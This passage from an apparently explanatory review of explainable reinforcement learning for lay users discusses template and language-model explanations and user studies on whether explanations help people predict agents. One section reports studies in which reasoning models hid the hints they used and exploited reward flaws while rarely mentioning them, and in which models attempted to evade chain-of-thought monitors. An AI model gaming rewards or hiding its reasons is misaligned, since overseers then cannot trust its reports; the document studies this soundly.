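There may also be nothing to fill a template with. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested an older method by Hayes and Shah that answers questions such as "When will you do this?" The method lists the combinations of predicates in which the agent took the action, then simplifies the list. If the agent has taken the action at least once in every possible combination, there is no condition left to report. The method therefore produced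 no explanations in Mountain Car or in a pole-balancing task.

The robot would cause the same problem. It took the long corridor on 35 of 50 visits when the short one was wet and on 25 of 150 when it was dry. If "wet" is the only predicate, the method can't explain the detour because the robot took it in both conditions, even though the detour was about four times as likely when the floor was wet.

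The great advantage of templates is that they add no claims, so a sentence is correct if the contents of its gaps are correct. A language model writes more naturally, but it can add claims that were not in its input.

### Giving a language model the decision path

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, limit such inventions by telling the language model which conditions led to the decision. Their method has three steps:

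1. Train a decision tree to imitate the agent. This is necessary only once per agent.
2. For the decision in question, follow the tree from its first question to the action at the end, and record every condition on the way.
3. Turn the conditions into plain statements and give them to a language model, together with the action, a description of the environment and three sample explanations by a human expert.

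For the robot, the statements might be "the short corridor is wet" and "the detour takes less than a minute". The model could then write, "The robot took the long corridor because the short one was wet and the detour was short." Its instructions also include a warning that the agent may not act sensibly, so that the model doesn't invent a good reason for a bad decision.

Zhang and colleagues say that their method needs only observed states and actions, but they train the tree with DAgger, which also requires querying the agent. Their software gives an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action. The trees matched between 83% and 100% of the agents' actions in a search-and-rescue game, 78% in Pac-Man and 75% in BabyAI, where an agent has to find a red ball among other objects. About a quarter of the decisions in BabyAI would therefore get no explanation. That is better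 than a wrong explanation, but even when the actions match, the tree can choose the action for a different reason than the agent did.

The accuracy tests used hand-written policies instead of trained agents, so the researchers knew the true reason for every action. They compared explanations based on the path with two alternatives. In one, the language model received a sample of the agent's past states and actions, and in the other, only the present situation and the action. Another language model ranked the results, and the path version usually came first. In Pac-Man, a partial exception, GPT-4's explanations without information about past behaviour came first for correctness in 40% of cases, compared with 32% for those based on the path.

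A human expert also checked GPT-4's explanations in the search-and-rescue game, where a medic and an engineer search 20 rooms for victims, some of them under rubble. The table shows how often the explanations identified the agent's strategy:

| The agent's strategy | Path | Sample of behaviour | Present situation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as it finds them | 90% | 60% | 70% |
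| Explore every room first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow a fixed route and ignore everything else | 80% | 5% | 0% |

The first two rows cover situations where both of those strategies would lead to the same action, and each figure is based on 20 explanations. Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that an agent in a rescue game was there to rescue people. Because this assumption is reasonable, the errors it causes are hard to notice. If a language model were told only that a delivery robot had taken the longer corridor, it might tell the resident that the robot was avoiding a crowd.

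The path was less useful for details. When the exploring agent was on its way to a distant room, the explanations named its strategy correctly in 90% of cases but its destination in only 25%. The path also covers just one decision. When a rescuing agent was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted the following action from the explanation only 40% of the time, compared with 75% for explanations based on sampled behaviour.

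The agent on the fixed route shows that a model can predict an agent's actions well without explaining them well. With sampled behaviour, GPT-4 predicted 65% of this agent's next actions because it had noticed that the agent moved north and south, but it identified the strategy in only 5% of cases.

The much newer language models now available might learn more from the sampled behaviour, which did contain evidence of the strategy. But no model can reliably tell which of two strategies an agent is using from a single situation that fits both.

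### Whether people notice false statements

Zhang and colleagues then tested the explanations on 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched a search-and-rescue agent without knowing its strategy, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation was based on the path, based on sampled behaviour, provided by a human expert, or just a list of the conditions on the path.

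The odds of a correct prediction were at least four times as high with the path-based explanations as with sampled behaviour, the list of conditions or no explanation. The three odds ratios are 4, 14 and 18, but the paper's main text and appendix assign them to different comparisons. The path-based explanations and the expert's did not differ significantly, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. The large gain over the list of conditions is the best evidence that the wording matters, since the list and the path-based explanations contained the same information about the agent.

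Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations to those based on sampled behaviour, even though the latter had left them much worse at predicting. In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it anyway because it could have been true of a different agent.

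Participants also marked any statements they thought were false or illogical. Their marks had no significant relation to which statements were actually false. This is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that people cannot reliably detect false statements, because the estimated odds ratio of 1.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10. People might be fairly good at spotting errors or slightly worse than chance. Designers still shouldn't rely on readers to catch them.

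The false statements did not significantly affect predictions either, probably because an explanation can get a detail wrong and still make the right main point. Suppose the resident reads that the robot took the long corridor "because the short one was wet and its door was jammed", when the door was fine. She will still correctly predict that the robot avoids the wet corridor, but she may also needlessly call the caretaker about the door, a harm that a prediction test would not reveal.

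### Checking the words before anyone reads them

If readers can't be expected to find the errors, the software or its designers have to. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) studied agents that balanced a pole or landed a spacecraft. They gave language models each agent's state, its action and numbers showing how strongly each part of the state had influenced that action. When the models simply reasoned step by step and wrote an explanation, their reasoning was often wrong.

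Larger models wrote better explanations when they repeatedly criticised and revised their drafts while a language model scored each version. On average, logical consistency rose by 23% and agreement with the influence figures by 17%. Smaller models benefited more from additional training on this kind of reasoning, with gains of 58% and 52%. Another language model's ratings of the explanations agreed closely with human ratings (a correlation of 0.88), so much of the checking could be automated. However, this check compares the text with the influence figures, not with the agent, so a text that accurately repeats misleading figures will still get a good score.

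Terra and colleagues turn the text explanation back into rules and compare them with the agent's behaviour. If the robot's explanation is "I take the long corridor when the short one is wet," the resulting rule predicts the long corridor when the short one is wet and the short corridor when it is dry. In the 200 recorded visits to the fork, this rule would correctly predict the robot's choice 35 + 125 = 160 times, or 80%.

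In their system, a language model turns the user's question into a database query. Other software groups the matching records and finds the conditions that each group's records share, and a template puts these conditions into words. They also tried three language models in place of the template, but the models left out some of the information. They then convert the text into rules, compare the rules with the recorded actions, and let the rules control the agent in its environment.

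In Mountain Car, the best rules matched 94% of the agent's recorded actions and sometimes got the car up the hill. In a moon-landing exercise, when the text could describe each reading only as "low" or "high", explanations from either this method or Hayes and Shah's matched just over 40% of the actions on average. A reader could not have told from the wording that the moon-landing explanations were so much less accurate than the Mountain Car one.

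More precise descriptions were more accurate but also longer. Across four environments, using five levels for each reading instead of two raised the average accuracy from 75% to 80% and the number of conditions from about 15 to 20. One explanation, for an agent that tilts mobile-phone antennas, starts with five conditions on measures such as interference and signal quality, followed by "or" and five more, and a lay reader would probably not finish it.

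This check also can't tell whether the robot is avoiding slips or wheel marks, because both explanations would become the same rule.

### Choosing a method to answer the question

The resident also doesn't know which explanation method suits her question. In *TalkToAgent*, a language model called the coordinator reads the question and picks a tool, which may calculate the influence of each reading, simulate the expected rewards or compare the agent's behaviour with an alternative. Another language model then describes the resulting charts. If the alternative requires a new policy, one model writes the code, a second checks it and a third suggests corrections.

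The researchers tested the coordinator on 90 questions about an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. With a few examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1 chose the right tool 97.5% of the time, and the smallest model they tried did so 89% of the time. But they had written every question to fit one of the tools. The coordinator would return an error if the resident asked where her parcel was, which is a question about the task, like many in Wachowiak and colleagues' collection.

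The software can choose the right tool for a user's question and still misinterpret the question. If a user asks what would happen if the agent behaved more "conservatively", the software moves each setting only a fraction of the way from its previous value to the value the agent chose. With a fraction of 0.3, if the agent chooses to raise a pump from 2 volts to 4, the software raises it to 2.6. This interpretation is sensible for a pump. But a resident who asks for a more cautious robot probably wants fewer collisions, and slower changes of direction could cause more of them. The software should therefore tell her how it has interpreted the word.

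*TalkToAgent* is designed for domain experts. Its developers did not run a user study, but judged the written explanations themselves from a few examples. *TalkToAgent* also needs the agent's policy network and a simulator, which the delivery company may not have.

### Templates compared with conversation

The best comparison between templates and conversation comes from planning, where software works out a sequence of actions from a description of the task instead of learning by trial and error. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, 131 people had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon by choosing among 19 goals, each worth a certain number of points. Many of the goals conflicted. One group picked questions from a menu and got template answers. The other could type questions to a language model or click on suggested ones. The same planning software worked out the answers for both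 groups.

The two groups' plans were almost equally good. The conversation group averaged 20.8 points out of a possible 27 and the template group 20.5, and both took about 14 minutes. But the conversation group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. Within that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, which was not true of the template group. Putting more effort into the conversation may have improved their plans, but people who were better at the task may also have asked more questions.

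About 62% of the questions the conversation group asked were suggested ones, which the researchers had added after lay people in a pilot study struggled to think of questions. Half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer. The language model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, but nobody measured whether its answers accurately conveyed the planner's results.

For the delivery company, this suggests starting with templates and a few suggested questions on the resident's phone, such as "Why is it taking the long way?" and "When will it arrive?" If she types a different question, a language model could interpret it, and a template would still provide the answer. The answers would be somewhat less fluent, but the company would know exactly which answers the robot could give her.

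Adding text from a language model to a chart also makes people feel better informed. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts that explained ordinary prediction models, such as one for credit risk. Everyone saw the charts both with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, people rated their own understanding higher on a five-point scale (3.96, up from 3.61), and also their trust in the prediction (4.01, up from 3.76). People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most.

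The study didn't test what people had understood, and their ratings can rise without their understanding becoming more accurate. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text might create only an illusion of understanding. Some texts included favorable information that the chart didn't show. The text about faulty circuit boards, where rated understanding rose most, mentioned that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That figure could make people trust a prediction whether or not they could read the chart. In an earlier study with 63 other people, texts by the much older GPT-4o produced slightly larger gains, so the ratings may depend more on having a text than on how good it is.

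### Agents that state their own reasons

Some agents are language models, trained partly by reinforcement learning, that write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is already in plain words, but it may leave out what actually determined the action.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured how often models' written reasoning mentions the hints they use in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note giving away an answer, and examined cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Further reinforcement learning made models mention the hints more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. The researchers also trained models in six environments where a flaw let them earn rewards for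 wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the environments they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages may not hold for current models. The models could also easily use the hints without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the hidden task hard enough that the models had to reason in writing, and the models then revealed much more of what they were doing. A stated reason is therefore more believable when the agent had to work out the decision in writing.

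Choosing between two corridors takes little reasoning. If a language model controlled the delivery robot and wrote "I am taking the long corridor because the short one is wet", the company should still check that reason, as it would with any other agent, by testing which corridor the robot chooses when given a dry floor as input.

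## Testing whether lay people understand the agent better

Suppose the company has confirmed that its robot takes the long corridor because of the wet floor, and has explained this in a clear sentence. It still doesn't know whether the explanation helps the resident predict what the robot will do tomorrow. Only a test with people can show that, and few researchers run one. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* reports that Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of the 74 papers they surveyed. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, also notes a lack of studies that tested explanations of complex models, including reinforcement learning agents, on non-experts.

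### Setting up the test

The test needs questions with a known right answer. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compare several kinds, which could be adapted to the robot like this:

| Task | Question about the robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Which corridor will it take? | People may guess right, and one action reveals little about a long plan |
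| Identify the goal | Is it avoiding slips or wheel marks? | Someone has to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Identify the next sub-goal | Is it heading for the lift or the charging station? | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Change the situation | What would make it take the other corridor? | Finding the smallest change can take a lot of computation |

Researchers can also ask participants which of two agents performs better, as Amir and Amir did with their video summaries. The choice of task limits which explanations a study can test. If participants have to predict the robot's next action, a sentence that names that action gives away the answer. If they have to say what the robot would do in a different situation, a counterfactual explanation does the same.

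Gyevnar and Towers call such measures "objective" because they record what people do, not what people think of the explanation. The word can cause confusion, since *XRL-Bench* (2024) uses "objective evaluation" for tests that involve no people.

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, because people can often answer correctly without one. In the 200 recorded visits to the fork, the robot took the short corridor 140 times. A resident who always answered "the short one" would therefore be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about wet floors. If the company asked about equal numbers of long and short trips, this strategy would score only 50%. Someone who predicted the long corridor on wet days and the short one on dry days would score about 74%. Nobody can expect to reach 100%, because the robot doesn't always make the same choice in the same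 situation.

A third group could get an empty explanation, such as "I took the long corridor because it was the best route." *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used all three groups in a study of 189 people choosing the best age to start claiming US retirement benefits. During practice, one group received useful explanations, for example that people with long lifespans should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group received text that only restated what they already knew. In the later test, the average error was 2.5 years with useful explanations, 2.9 with none and 3.1 with empty ones. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was significant, although the group with useful explanations also earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than the group with none. People were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were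 useful or empty, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown the difference.

Participants should show that they can read the explanation before the questions start. Someone who thinks a bright patch on a saliency map means danger will do badly even if the map is accurate. Researchers should also remove anything that gives away the answer. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) did both in their study of Pac-Man agents, *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. Participants played the game themselves and had to pass quizzes on its rules and on the explanations, and the videos hid the score so that nobody could use it to pick the better agent.

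Researchers can still ask people how confident or satisfied they are, as long as they report this separately from accuracy. Some evaluations only collect opinions. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) asked 12 people whether two explanations made sense, and nine said yes to each without having to reread it. These answers don't show whether any of them could have predicted what the agent would do next.

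### Describing an agent and predicting it

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people in two-hour laboratory sessions at Oregon State University. The study excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack an object in one of four parts of the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation, a second saw saliency maps, a third saw reward decomposition shown as bars, and a fourth saw both.

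At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on whether they included four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score. Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group that saw none (p = 0.005). To separate the two effects, the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't, and did the same for saliency maps. Reward bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), but the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

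The descriptions also show what people learned from the reward bars. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen the bars. Eight people noticed that the agent expected to be penalised for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight had seen the bars. Only about half of the participants had, so this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The mistaken expectation was left over from the agent's random moves during training, the known weakness of drSARSA. Lay people can therefore find a fault that an engineer would want to know about, although very few of them did. The evidence for the saliency maps is weaker. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death had seen the maps, but seven or eight would be expected by chance.

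However, no group got better at predicting the agent's actions over the 14 decisions. In some situations, such as when the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did no better than guessing. For three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. One person without explanations expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health, and was right. Some people with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account and got confused. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

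So the group that described the agent best was not reliably better at predicting it. People can also predict a model well without being able to describe it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using a simulated classifier that sorted curves into two classes. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions correctly, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule behind the decisions. A company has to decide which ability it cares about. The resident mostly needs to predict the robot, while the engineer would learn more from a description that reveals a fault.

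### Video clips with and without saliency maps

Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people online to judge three Pac-Man agents. One had trained on the ordinary score, one only on power pills, and one on the ordinary score with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Participants saw five short clips of each agent. Half saw random clips, and the other half saw clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Half of each group also saw saliency maps, drawn in green over the video.

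In the first task, people named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining a point for each correct object and losing one for each wrong object. In the second task, they chose which of two agents should play for them and earned a bonus for picking the better one. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Average object score | Better agent chosen |
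|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved the object scores with and without maps, and significantly improved people's choice of agent when there were no maps. People who saw plain random clips did hardly better than chance at choosing an agent.

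The maps didn't significantly improve either score. With random clips, they seemed to help people choose the better agent (p = 0.062), but the object score fell by half. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement, so it's unknown whether this fall was significant. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, people who saw the maps wrote slightly better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088), mainly because more of them realised that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. This was true of all three agents, so noticing it didn't help people tell them apart.

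Many participants may have ignored the maps, since fewer than a third of the justifications they gave for their answers mentioned the green highlighting. The highlighting moved with the video, which made it hard to follow, whereas Anderson and colleagues had used still images.

### Identifying the agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* gave 100 people a harder task. The agents had learned to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. The last goal tested whether people would recognise behaviour that no human player would want. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each, choosing the agent's goal from the four options.

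The explanations were a video of the agent in a similar situation during its training, a forecast in words and a chart of its rewards over the next 40 steps, a sentence naming its next action, and a saliency map made with SARFA. The bottom row of the table gives the results expected if all 100 people guessed.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least one of four right | People with three or four right |
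|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 91 | 44 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 87 | 9 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 72 | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 67 | 5 |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 68 | 5 |

Some of these differences from 25% could be luck. Each kind of explanation received 400 answers, so the standard error, the typical distance between the result and 25% if everyone guessed, is

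√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

About 95% of results from chance alone would fall within two standard errors of 25%, or between roughly 21% and 29%. The 28.7% for the next action is therefore not clearly above chance, and the 22.5% for the saliency maps is not clearly below it. The result for the reward forecast is more than four standard errors above chance, and the result for the video is about 13 standard errors above.

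This calculation treats the 400 answers as independent, but each person gave four of them. Someone who misunderstands the forecast chart will probably get several of their four questions wrong. In the most extreme case, everyone would get all four right or all four wrong, which would in effect leave only 100 independent answers and double the standard error to 4.3 points. The forecast result would still be 2.3 standard errors above chance, but the next-action result would be less than one standard error above it. In addition, five people answered each question, so an unusually easy or hard question could shift the results a little further.

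The forecast's success came mainly from one goal. People recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. With the next-action sentences, people also did best on one goal, recognising the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. However, they chose "survive" for 36% of all the next-action questions, whatever the agent's goal, so favouring that answer would by itself have got them about 36% right on the surviving agent.

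Participants did clearly better than chance on every goal only with the video, and even then they made systematic mistakes. When the agent was eating dots, 46 answers named energy pills and ghosts and only 41 named dots. The most accurate participant got nine of the 16 questions right across the four kinds of explanation.

The survey had no group without explanations. The next-action sentences come close, because Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can serve as a baseline. The video added 24 points over those sentences, but only the video let people watch the agent play. The survey didn't test an ordinary recording, which might have helped just as much.

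### Why saliency maps led people to the wrong goal

With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often thought that the dot-eating agent's goal was to get energy pills and ghosts, and that the agent with that goal was meant to survive. The clearest case was the agent whose goal was to lose a life, where eating dots got 37 of about 100 answers and the next most popular option got 25. People seem to have drawn similar wrong conclusions from the maps instead of guessing at random.

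One likely reason is that a map shows where something matters but not why. If the map highlights a ghost, the agent may be chasing it, fleeing from it or trying to get caught.

People also tend to assume that a network uses the picture as they would. The researchers think this is why the maps misled people about the goals. Huber and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their agents apparently didn't pay direct attention to the objects they were rewarded for. A person who expects the power-pill agent to "look at" power pills will misread its map, even if the map is accurate. In Huber and colleagues' pilot studies, the map of an agent that hadn't yet learned what was important had highlighting spread over many areas. Some people thought this agent was good because they took the spread as a sign that it considered more information.

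The test also put SARFA at a disadvantage, because its maps mark what matters for the next action, while the question was about a goal many steps away. People might do better with the maps if they were asked which object affected a particular move. But a lay person who sees a map without instructions is likely to use it to guess the agent's goal, so the mistakes are still relevant.

### Why people's own ratings are a poor guide

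In the goal survey, people also rated their confidence in each answer. They were confident or very confident about 859 of the 1,600 answers, but only 38% of those were right, compared with 31% of the rest. Confidence was a somewhat useful sign of accuracy with the video, where very confident answers were right 60% of the time. With the next-action sentences, very confident answers were right only 21% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

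The ratings of the explanations were no better a guide to accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their understanding of the agent's goal at 3.56 with the video and 3.50 with the next-action sentences, although their accuracy differed by 24 points. The reward forecast got the lowest rating, 3.01, but led to the second-highest accuracy. People may have been rating how easy the explanation was to read. A sentence such as "The agent will move left" is clear but reveals very little about the agent's goal.

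Ratings can be even less informative when an explanation is inaccurate. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people heatmaps that overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part of the curve that determined the classifier's decision. The correlations between people's ratings and the accuracy of their predictions were weak to moderate (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly close to zero otherwise. With the 70% and 55% heatmaps, people predicted only 54% and 53% of the decisions correctly, where guessing would give 50%, yet 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

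Ratings can still reveal effects that test scores miss. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play a cooking game with a trained agent. For some of them, the agent announced what it was about to do, either in text or aloud. The announcements made no significant difference to average scores (114 with announcements, 125 without). But people who heard the agent speak rated their bond with it lower, at 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for no announcements.

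Fernandes and Sardinha attribute this to the agent reconsidering its choice at every step, which meant it sometimes announced one thing and did another. The mismatch was harder to miss when the agent spoke. If the delivery robot is going to talk to residents, the company would want to know about this effect. One person in the text group noticed the messages only in the last of four rounds, so a test should also check whether people noticed the explanations.

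### Whether knowledge of AI helps

It is unclear whether a lack of technical knowledge caused the low scores in the goal survey. The researchers tried to predict each person's accuracy from their knowledge of AI, knowledge of the game, age, gender and education. Together, these accounted for about 22% of the variation (R² = 0.221), but the researchers concluded that none of them predicted performance. That conclusion is too strong, because with 100 people, five irrelevant characteristics would account for only about 5% by chance. At least one of the characteristics probably mattered, but the R² doesn't show whether it was knowledge of AI.

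Most of the variation remains unexplained in any case, so a short introduction to AI probably wouldn't have made the weaker explanations effective. The survey provides less evidence about specialists because it recruited from the general public. In Huber and colleagues' study, 17 of the people who completed the task of choosing the better agent had taken an AI course or done AI research. Among those 17, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps averaged 2.5 correct choices out of three, compared with 1.6 for people who saw the clips without maps. Each group had only four or five people, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is consistent with the pilot studies, in which people familiar with machine learning found the maps easier to interpret.

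### How far the results apply to the resident

Most of these participants were paid to take part online, and some may have rushed. In the goal survey, people who took longer were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.33), and the researchers said they would add attention checks if they ran it again. Huber and colleagues excluded participants who apparently hadn't watched all the videos, five from one task and 11 from the other.

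Participants also spent little time with the explanations. Half of those in the goal survey finished within about 14 minutes, having learned four kinds of explanation and answered 16 questions. The resident may meet her robot every day for a year. Short studies can't show whether she is more likely to get used to a format that was confusing at first or to learn the robot's habits so well that she no longer needs an explanation.

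All the agents played games, and many of the participants were experienced players. In Anderson and colleagues' study, 78% had spent at least ten hours on strategy games, and Fernandes and Sardinha's participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Experience can help people understand an agent's tactics, but it can also mislead them. For example, someone who knows Pac-Man may not consider that an agent could be trying to lose.

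Many studies are too small to detect a modest benefit. Fernandes and Sardinha calculated that their 38 participants were enough to detect only large effects, and Zhang and colleagues tested their causal graphs on eight experienced players. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, with 20 test questions each, to detect a difference of about nine percentage points.

The most serious limitation is that the goal survey imitated debugging, in which a developer checks what an agent has learned to pursue. Residents rarely need to do this. Someone who can't tell which reward function a robot was trained on may still correctly expect a late parcel on a wet day. The delivery company could run a more relevant test by giving one group of residents the sentence about the wet floor and another group only a notice of the delay. Both groups would then predict the robot's route and arrival time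 for 20 new trips, including some with a wet floor and a low battery.
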